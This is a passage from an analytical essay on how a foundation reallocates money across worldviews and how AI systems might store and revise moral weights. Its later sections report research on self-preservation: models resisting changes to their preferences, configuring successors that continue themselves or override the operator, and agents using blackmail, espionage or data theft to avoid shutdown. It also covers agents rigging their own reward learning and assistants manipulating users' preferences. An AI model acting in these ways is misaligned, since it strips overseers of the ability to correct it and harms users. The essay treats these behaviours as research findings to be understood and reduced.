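(1.6 × (1 + 0.25 × 0.77)) / (1.18 × (1 + 0.25 × 0.50)) ≈ 1.44.

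GiveWell's recommendations now looked 44 per cent better, although the programmes themselves had not improved. This correction was larger than the gap Berger and Oehlsen had expected in 2023, when they thought GiveWell's marginal grants would fall short of their own by up to about 30 per cent. Their decision to wait looks sensible, because ending their support at once in 2023 would have rested partly on a difference that their method could not measure reliably.

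Opportunities and assets had also changed. GiveWell raised $307 million from other donors in 2024, well below its median projection of $421 million, which left stronger programmes without funding. Good Ventures' assets had grown by about 50 per cent since the end of 2023. Even so, the bar fell only from about 2,100x to 2,000x, partly because Coefficient Giving had kept finding good grants in new areas.

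The 44 per cent revision is hard to classify as a change in credences, opportunities or assets. It changed the estimated value of existing opportunities, but did so by giving more weight to a sceptical method of estimation. Since worldviews include assumptions about method, this may be the closest the organisation has come to publishing a numerical change of credence. However, the organisation used the number to compare grants, not to set a worldview's share.

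### Berger and Reid on diversification

Berger, now the chief executive, and his colleague Otis Reid disagreed about whether GiveWell should get anything extra for diversification. Coefficient Giving's own grants in global health are often risky bets on policy or research, while GiveWell mostly recommends direct services with stronger evidence. Berger saw some additional value in supporting this safer giving, even if it were slightly less cost-effective. Reid thought the comparison of returns already accounted for the benefits.

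Reid's objection has force because the new correction already gives GiveWell's scepticism equal weight, so a bonus for the same scepticism would count it twice. Berger would need a reason that the estimates leave out, and Karnofsky gave one in his 2018 plan. He thought the other board members would probably agree that, without a substantial amount of straightforward charity, they would worry more about deceiving themselves over their ambitious projects. Adjusting the estimates cannot fully address that worry, because the people adjusting them may be deceiving themselves too.

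The disagreement has had little visible effect on budgets. In December 2025 both men expected the two organisations' marginal grants to be about equally good, so they could support the same allocation for different reasons. But if GiveWell's grants fell, say, 10 per cent below the bar, Reid would want to move money away until returns were equal again, whereas Berger might accept the gap. Neither has said how large a gap diversification could justify.

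### The surge of 2026

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised the year's commitment from $175 million to $1 billion and lowered its bar to about 1,000x, or $100 for a year of healthy life. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) called this a one-off surge. The main reason was that Coefficient Giving expected Good Ventures and other donors to have much more to give in future. Its models generally favour smooth spending over time, so expecting much more money later was a reason to spend more now. Spending early would also give charities time to hire and expand before the larger sums arrived.

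Coefficient Giving calculated that its new bar was equivalent to about 4.5x in GiveWell's units. GiveWell had lowered its threshold from 8x to 6x earlier in the year, and estimated that this might add about $90 million of grants (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). At 6x, GiveWell was still turning down programmes that Coefficient Giving would have rated above some of its own. Coefficient Giving said it would consider raising its bar or moving more money to GiveWell if GiveWell's threshold stayed at 6x.

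A second cause was a change in credence about technology rather than morality. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures had become more confident that AI might transform the world, and expected it sooner. If that went safely, the world could become so much richer that it needed less global health aid, which is a reason to spend a fixed global health budget sooner. The change in belief also led them to spend more on AI safety. A new credence can therefore affect when a worldview's money is spent as well as how much it gets.

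The expected funding was very uncertain. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) described it as the product of three quantities: the value of some extremely volatile assets, the fraction that would soon go to philanthropy, and the fraction of that for global health and wellbeing. If each could be half or double its central estimate, the product could range from an eighth of the central forecast to eight times as much. Coefficient Giving thought the funding was as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero.

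On 30 November, less than five months after the "one-off" increase, the funder committed another $3.5 billion. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) said that $1.5 billion was for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion was for malaria over two years. The main reason he gave was that Good Ventures' founders, Tuna and Moskovitz, wanted to spend faster. He said this made sense given expected funding and the time charities need to grow. He did not repeat July's argument about AI. A preference for earlier giving is a different reason from having more assets, finding better projects or revising a credence, and it can move just as much money.

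Coefficient Giving also commits money before granting it. By the time of Reid's announcement, it had funded about $373 million of the $1 billion it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported in September that spending on AI safety and biosecurity was also rising quickly. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

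| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 expected |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | Over 150 by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations, committed | 100 a year on average | 100 a year on average | 1,000 |

As recently as March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. The September announcement gave two main reasons for urgency: shorter expected timelines for transformative AI and the prospect of new donors. Budgets for AI, biosecurity and global health all grew, so none of the three had to be cut to fund another. However, when the total grows this fast, a worldview's share can fall even if its budget doubles.

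### Credence and assets that move together

AI progress makes it especially hard to separate the causes of the 2026 increases. Faster progress raises both the credence that AI will soon transform the world and the value of companies that build it. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. They moved a stake that would now be worth billions of dollars into an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Coefficient Giving has not named the volatile assets behind its forecasts, so the link to this stake is unconfirmed. But Berger wrote in the letter that the AI boom seemed likely to produce a surge of new philanthropy. The same news could thus change both the funder's beliefs and its expected budget, and outsiders have only the funder's own account of which mattered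 more.

The letter also gives a rare description of how a credence changed. Berger had begun each of the last few years partly expecting AI progress to slow down, but each year it continued. Berger now regards continued fast progress as the default. Repeated surprises in the same direction can be a sign of updating too little, though they may also be bad luck. A fund that updated too little and also smoothed its spending would respond to the evidence more cautiously than it intended.

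### Four worldviews without published shares

Coefficient Giving now lists four worldviews:

- Global Health and Wellbeing, which generally favours measurable gains, often for very poor people;
- Global Catastrophic Risk, which focuses on preventing unlikely but extreme harms;
- Scientific and Technological Progress, which emphasises improvements in discovery and innovation that build on one another;
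- Animal-Inclusive, which extends moral concern to other animals.

The list differs from Karnofsky's in ways that make shares hard to compare over time. Scientific research now counts as a worldview, whereas in 2018 it had its own money for practical reasons that applied to every worldview. The long-term worldview has no direct successor. In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" because it thought AI and pandemics were also near-term threats. Someone who cares only about people alive today could now support much of that portfolio, so more money for it need not mean more credence in the moral importance of future generations.

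Coefficient Giving appears never to have published its credence in any of these worldviews, or the total share that each receives. The 2025 amounts for AI and biosecurity in the table give a rough estimate of the share for long-term causes. They total $416 million, at most about 42 per cent of the more than $1 billion the funder directed that year. Karnofsky had expected long-term causes to receive at least 50 per cent, but the difference does not show that the plan failed, because he meant a share of all capital over the funder's lifetime, and the $416 million may omit other work on catastrophic risks.

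Without the credences, outsiders cannot tell whether the shares tracked them, lagged behind them or were unrelated to them. The record does show that a committed supporter of worldview diversification can make very large revisions for reasons that have little to do with moral credences. Other foundations may behave differently, since few depend so heavily on two donors or lose about half the value of their assets in a year, as Open Philanthropy did in 2022. Berger wrote in 2024 that he expected to revisit the division between global health and catastrophic risks before the end of 2026. The increases announced that year did not include a new split.

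## AI systems that keep learning

An AI system could store its moral credences as explicit numbers, so that anyone with access to the code could read them and see when each one changed. Researchers have built small experimental systems that work this way, but the large language models behind today's chatbots and agents contain no explicit credences. Any moral weights a language model has lie mostly in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually change the parameters only when they produce a new version. But the model's behaviour also depends on the instructions an operator gives it and on any memory it keeps of a user, and both can change from one conversation to the next.

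A model's values can still change after its developer stops training it, because instructions alone can shift them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports tests on small versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, two openly available models. Prompts could shift most of the values in a standard ten-part profile, although a few, such as power and tradition, were much harder to move.

### Credences set by the designer

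In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and a single function defines the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) instead gave each moral theory its own function and an explicit credence. If the theories share a scale, the agent can maximise expected choiceworthiness. If they don't, Ecoffet and Lehman proposed that each theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on how large its numbers are. This is close to the proportional rule, except that theories receive votes instead of money.

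They tried two voting systems. In Nash voting, every theory gets the same budget of votes to use for or against actions during the task. The system multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. A separately trained part of the agent casts each theory's votes and learns to vote tactically. Variance voting prevents this by using each theory's true ratings of the actions. It rescales them so that every theory's ratings vary equally on average, then weights them by credence.

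The tests used small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can divert it towards one bystander. Under utilitarianism, every death counts equally. Under the deontological theory, only harm that the agent causes counts, so doing nothing is better. With Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, however large X was, because both theories used their whole voting budget on the one decision. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, the theories used fewer votes on the first if little was at stake in it, and X began to affect the result.

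Under variance voting, X mattered even in a single problem. In a simplified case, the trolley is equally likely to threaten 2 people or 10. Diverting it is 1 or 9 points better by utilitarian standards, and 1 point worse in either case by deontological standards. Variance voting divides each theory's ratings by their typical spread, which is about 3.2 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. The agent then diverts the trolley to save 10 people if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 0.42, but to save 2 people only if it is above about 0.86.

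Variance voting also found compromises that Nash voting missed, but adding an irrelevant option could change its decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that was terrible on both theories and that the agent never chose. In many cases, its availability changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The new action increased the spread of the utilitarian ratings much more than that of the deontological ones, so rescaling weakened the utilitarian vote between those two options. Deontology gained influence although neither credence had changed. Someone auditing such a system would need to check each theory's actual influence on decisions as well as its recorded credence.

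Ecoffet and Lehman kept credences fixed and suggested taking them from the designer's beliefs or from a survey. They also trained agents across a wide range of credences, so that a designer could later enter new ones without retraining. Moving weight between theories in such a system takes almost no effort, so the effort of switching is no reason to move slowly, but noise in the credences still is. They left to future work the question of how an agent might revise its own credences from experience.

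### Adjusting credences to the situation

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) lets credences vary with the circumstances of a decision. Its example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital. The country is under blockade, and FROBO has time to save only one of two rooms. One holds scarce insulin that many diabetics may need if the blockade continues, and the other holds an unconscious patient. FROBO starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology.

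FROBO can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last, so the utilitarian case for the left room rests on poor calculations. Szabo and Modgil give the utilitarian assessment of that room a reliability of 0.1 and all other assessments a reliability of 1. One method multiplies each credence by the reliability and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the left room, utilitarianism's credence falls from 0.6 to 0.06 and deontology's stays at 0.4, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. A more cautious method replaces each credence with the reliability if that is lower, then rescales, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the left room.

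Suppose utilitarianism rates the left room 1 and the right room 0, while deontology rates them 0 and 3. Under the cautious method, the left room scores 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so FROBO saves the patient. It would also have done so with the original credences, which give the left room a score of only 0.6.

In another version, the adjustment changes the decision for the worse. A second form of utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates where it doesn't, replaces deontology. Both theories now rate the left room higher, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3. Only the second theory's rating of the right room is reliable, because it follows from a simple rule about saving lives. Multiplying by reliability leaves the credences for the left room at 0.6 and 0.4 but changes those for the right room to 0.13 and 0.87. The left room scores 2.2 and the right room about 2.61, so FROBO goes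 right even though both theories rate the left room higher.

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined figures, and they don't consider it a fault. But both theories' representatives would object, and the problem seems to be that FROBO treats a limit on its calculations as a reason to doubt a moral theory. A committed utilitarian who learned that FROBO predicts badly would trust its predictions less and remain a utilitarian. FROBO could likewise discount the number of lives it expects to save and leave its credences unchanged.

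Learning over time changes a system's starting credences, while adjusting to context does not. Once FROBO leaves the hospital, its credence in utilitarianism returns to 0.6, and it would make the same adjustment in an identical fire a year later. The designers choose the rule of adjustment beforehand, as in an advance agreement. Szabo and Modgil come closer to learning with an imagined assistant that helps a user, Sally, plan a holiday. It reminds her that she used to prefer good-value hotels, she replies that carbon emissions matter more on this trip, and it stores her answer for later use. Sally's views next year may then depend partly on which of her old remarks the assistant repeats.

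### A learner that can affect what it learns

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues analysed an agent that learns what its goal should be while acting on what it has learned so far. Their example is a child who will ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal. Success is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker and 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

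A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the agent's control settle the right goal and the agent can only discover them. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Which kind the child faces depends on what she knows about her parents:

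| What the child knows | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but she doesn't know on what | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the last row, the child chooses her career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent in this position may accept a loss by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1, whichever career she ends up wanting. The child still asks her mother, because that scores 10 − 1 = 9 and asking her father scores 1. Yet asking the mother is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor, which makes it the reverse of a Pareto improvement.

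A riggable learner may also avoid learning. In one experiment, a simulated agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if it asked them which career to pursue. Until it asked, it gave equal weight to doctor and banker, so it never asked and went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own reckoning but −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it. A fund's representative who leaves an unwelcome study unfunded has a similar incentive to influence future credences.

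Unriggable processes have the same martingale property as a coherent fund's credences, since the agent can't expect to move its goal in either direction. The agent can still manipulate such a process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that will play white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, and will be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards without swapping the sides. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it makes the swap, but after the swap it is rewarded for losing, which is much easier. A fund or developer who checked only whether an agent's goals drifted on average would miss this manipulation.

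Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process. A developer could tell an agent to pursue the goal that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message is not evidence about the goal it should pursue. Such a goal is hard to specify precisely. They add that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, which is awkward because many people want to be able to correct AI systems this way.

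### When people's preferences change too

Most AI systems take their values from people, and people can change their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a system's actions change the preferences a person uses to judge it. In the paper's simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. While he is sceptical, Bob rates this at −100. After seeing them once, he becomes a believer and rates each further showing at +100. If the system stops, he becomes sceptical again.

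What the system should do depends on which Bob is the judge. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers, including these four:

| Whose judgement counts | Best policy by that standard |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Show the theories, if there are more than two steps |
| Bob's at the start | Never show them to a sceptic; always show them to a believer |
| Bob's at the end | Show them, even if there is only one step |
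| Every possible Bob's | Do nothing |

Judging by Bob's preferences at each moment resembles full tracking, while judging by his initial preferences resembles fixed shares. Using his initial preferences can cause what Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If Bob was a believer when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him one and win him back if he starts to doubt. Retraining the system from time to time may not help, because if Bob still believes, he will ask it to keep doing the same thing.

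The last row is a version of the Pareto rule, since it allows only policies that every possible Bob likes at least as much as having no system. It is safe, but in this example it forbids the system from doing anything. Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight standards either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical. They also note that the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles judging by the end, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

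Later work has looked at how preferences change over long periods. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should aim to govern a system's influence on people's preferences, not only satisfy the preferences people already have. They argue that, among other things, people should be protected from manipulation and any changes should be ones they would endorse on reflection. This is a sensible aim, but the system may also influence that reflection, so a believer who has talked to the same assistant for years may sincerely endorse how it has changed him.

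Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. Every assistant keeps a model of its user's values and closes a fraction λ of the gap at each step, which is the gradual adjustment rule under another name. The assistant also pulls the user towards that model with strength α, and experience pulls the user towards whatever values suit current conditions with strength *w*. If those conditions change at a steady rate, the user ends up behind them by

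(α + λ)/(λ*w*) steps.

At the default values of 0.1 for α and λ and 0.05 for *w*, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for a user whom the assistant doesn't influence. Raising α to 0.4 increases the lag to 100 steps. Then raising λ to 0.5, so that the assistant learns faster, reduces the lag to 36. Slow learning by an influential assistant is therefore more harmful than slow reallocation by a foundation, because it holds back the values the assistant is trying to learn. A foundation can move its shares slowly without holding back its own credences.

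When conditions in the simulations changed suddenly, users took much longer to recover if α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. After an extreme change, users with a strongly influential assistant stayed badly adapted and kept relying on it, because it still agreed with them. However, the model assumes that one set of values is best at any time and that experience draws people towards it. It also includes nobody who tries to mislead the assistant, so it probably overstates the benefits of fast learning.

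### Do models protect their present values?

Armstrong and colleagues' agent judges its plans by the goal it will end up with. An agent that judges plans by its present goal has the opposite incentive, to prevent that goal from changing. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that a system unsure of its goal has much less reason to resist correction, because its idea of the goal may be wrong.

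A morally uncertain system should also welcome correction, but only if it expects the correction to be informative. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.6 in theory A and 0.4 in theory B, and scores 1 for following the true theory and 0 otherwise. Without correction, it follows A and expects a score of 0.6. Now suppose its developers will study the question and set its credence in A to 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability, and the system trusts their study. It will follow A in the first case and B in the second, so it expects ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.8 and should welcome the revision. If it thinks they will choose a theory by tossing a coin, it expects only 0.5 from accepting their choice, so it expects to do better by resisting. A developer who relies on moral uncertainty to make a system correctable therefore also needs the system to trust whoever corrects it.

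Hao and Ho's experiments in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tested how language models respond to such proposals. They trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues, which taught different versions that "I" referred to their parameters, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements. Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who proposed to replace one of these things without reducing performance, and asked the model to approve or reject the plan.

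Models trained to identify with their preferences rejected a change of preferences 24 percentage points more often, on average, than the original models did. Models trained to identify with their goal rejected a new goal 8 points more often. But models trained to identify with their model family became 17 to 35 points less likely to reject the other changes, including a change of preferences. So the way developers describe a model to itself may make its values easier or harder to revise.

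Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure a more capable successor. The original models chose one that followed the human operator 96 per cent of the time. Models that identified with their preferences chose this option 41 per cent of the time, made the successor a continuation of themselves 43 per cent of the time, and gave their own instructions priority over the operator's 17 per cent of the time. When Hao and Ho asked only whether the successor should keep the model's preferences, even the original models chose to keep them about 98 per cent of the time. All these were multiple-choice answers to imaginary situations, so they don't show whether a model would sabotage its own retraining.

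Another experiment, described in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*, came closer to testing how models act. In a simulated task, an AI agent learned that it was about to be shut down and could prevent this by blackmail, espionage or stealing data. Two Qwen models misbehaved in 54 and 68 per cent of cases. After training that first taught them why their values mattered, the rates fell to 7 and 5 per cent. The experiment involved shutdown rather than retraining, but a model that will blackmail someone to avoid shutdown might also do so to keep its goals. The result suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour considerably.

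Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and decide when to stop. In 54 runs, the two Claude models always declared that they had finished, while GPT-4o did so in only 11 per cent of runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and persisted even in a run of about 100 revisions. But Stroganov measured the values stated in the prompts, not the models' behaviour, and nobody was trying to change those values. The stability may also come from the models' parameters, which they could not alter.

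### What developers have published

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes it as an 84-page document written mainly for Claude. It replaced a 2023 version that, according to Fortune (2026), was a list of principles from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses the new text directly in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses.

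In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it wants Claude to handle real decisions with skill and judgement, including where there is moral uncertainty and disagreement. Unlike Ecoffet and Lehman, Anthropic asks for good judgement about competing values and doesn't supply a credence for each theory, so a change in Claude's moral weights would be as hard for outsiders to see as a change in a foundation's.

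OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which, according to Hao and Ho, forbids the assistant to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown as ends in themselves. This seems to rule out resisting retraining merely to stay the same. Whether it also rules out resistance by a model that has concluded the new values would harm its users is less clear.

In practice, the companies decide when to revise these documents. Anthropic's two versions appeared more than two years apart, and the company both wrote the second and trained models on it. A developer can therefore abandon any rule it has set itself, much as the funders of Good Ventures could.

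### Frozen, continuous or scheduled

A developer could freeze a system's moral weights, let them update continuously while the system is in use, or have people revise them at set times. AI researchers have directly studied some of the problems with each design, but others can only be inferred from the case of a foundation dividing its money.

| Design | From AI research | By analogy with philanthropy |
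|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Old preferences can lock in, and prompts can still change behaviour | Errors in the first estimate last, but later attempts to shift the weights gain nothing |
| Continuous updating | A learner may steer its own lessons, and openness to correction can bring weakness under pressure | Smoothing removes noise but does little against lasting influence |
| Scheduled revision by people | The system may already have influenced the people who revise it, and the effects of training are hard to predict | Reviews need independent judges and terms fixed in advance |

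Freezing the weights is most attractive for a system with a short life or little influence over its users. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, an assistant that never updates (λ = 0) permanently anchors its user to old values. If it also has no influence on the user, its errors don't spread to them. Freezing also means that people will compete over the moral weights before release rather than after, as they would over a fund's shares if those were about to be fixed.

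Continuous updating has the strongest theoretical case, including Critch's theorem about rewarding the better predictor. But a system that updates in use must be able to tell evidence from pressure. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) tested this on 800 medical questions. When a model's first answer was wrong, the researchers gave it valid evidence, and when it was right, they pressed it to change its answer without evidence. A model trained by one method accepted 98 per cent of the valid corrections, but met the combined standard of accepting valid corrections and resisting pressure on only 36 per cent of questions. Another scored 90 per cent overall but accepted only 60 per cent of the corrections.

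Researchers could at least measure the trade-off in medicine, where they can check changed answers against known correct ones, but nobody can say for certain which changes of mind about moral questions were corrections. A widely used system also receives arguments from far more people than a foundation's staff do, and some of them will keep trying until they find an argument that works. Averaging over many conversations would help if their errors were independent, but not if thousands of users copied the same argument.

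Scheduled revision gives people time to examine a proposed change and compare the old and new versions before it takes effect, but it doesn't guarantee that the change will do what they intend. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports an attempt to use the data from the later stages of training to predict how a model's values would change, but the results were inconclusive. A developer who trains a model to care more about animals has to test whether it does and whether anything else has changed, whereas a foundation that moves $10 million between programmes knows that the money has moved.

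Even so, scheduled revision seems the best of the three for a system that many people use for a long time. It avoids permanent lock-in, and unlike continuous updating, it doesn't let each persuasive user move the weights. Its main weakness is that people whom a system has influenced may ask for more of the same, as Carroll and colleagues point out about retraining. Frequent reviews don't fix this if the reviewers are heavy users of the system.

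Armstrong and colleagues' envelope suggests a partial fix. Developers could write down, before release, what would count as a reason to change the weights, and include in each review some people who had never used the system. Their views would be closer to what everyone would have thought without it. Carroll and colleagues point out that a similar standard ignores any real moral progress people make with a system's help. Non-users would also be harder to find each year, since they would have to be willing to keep avoiding a popular assistant. Even they might be influenced by the users around them.
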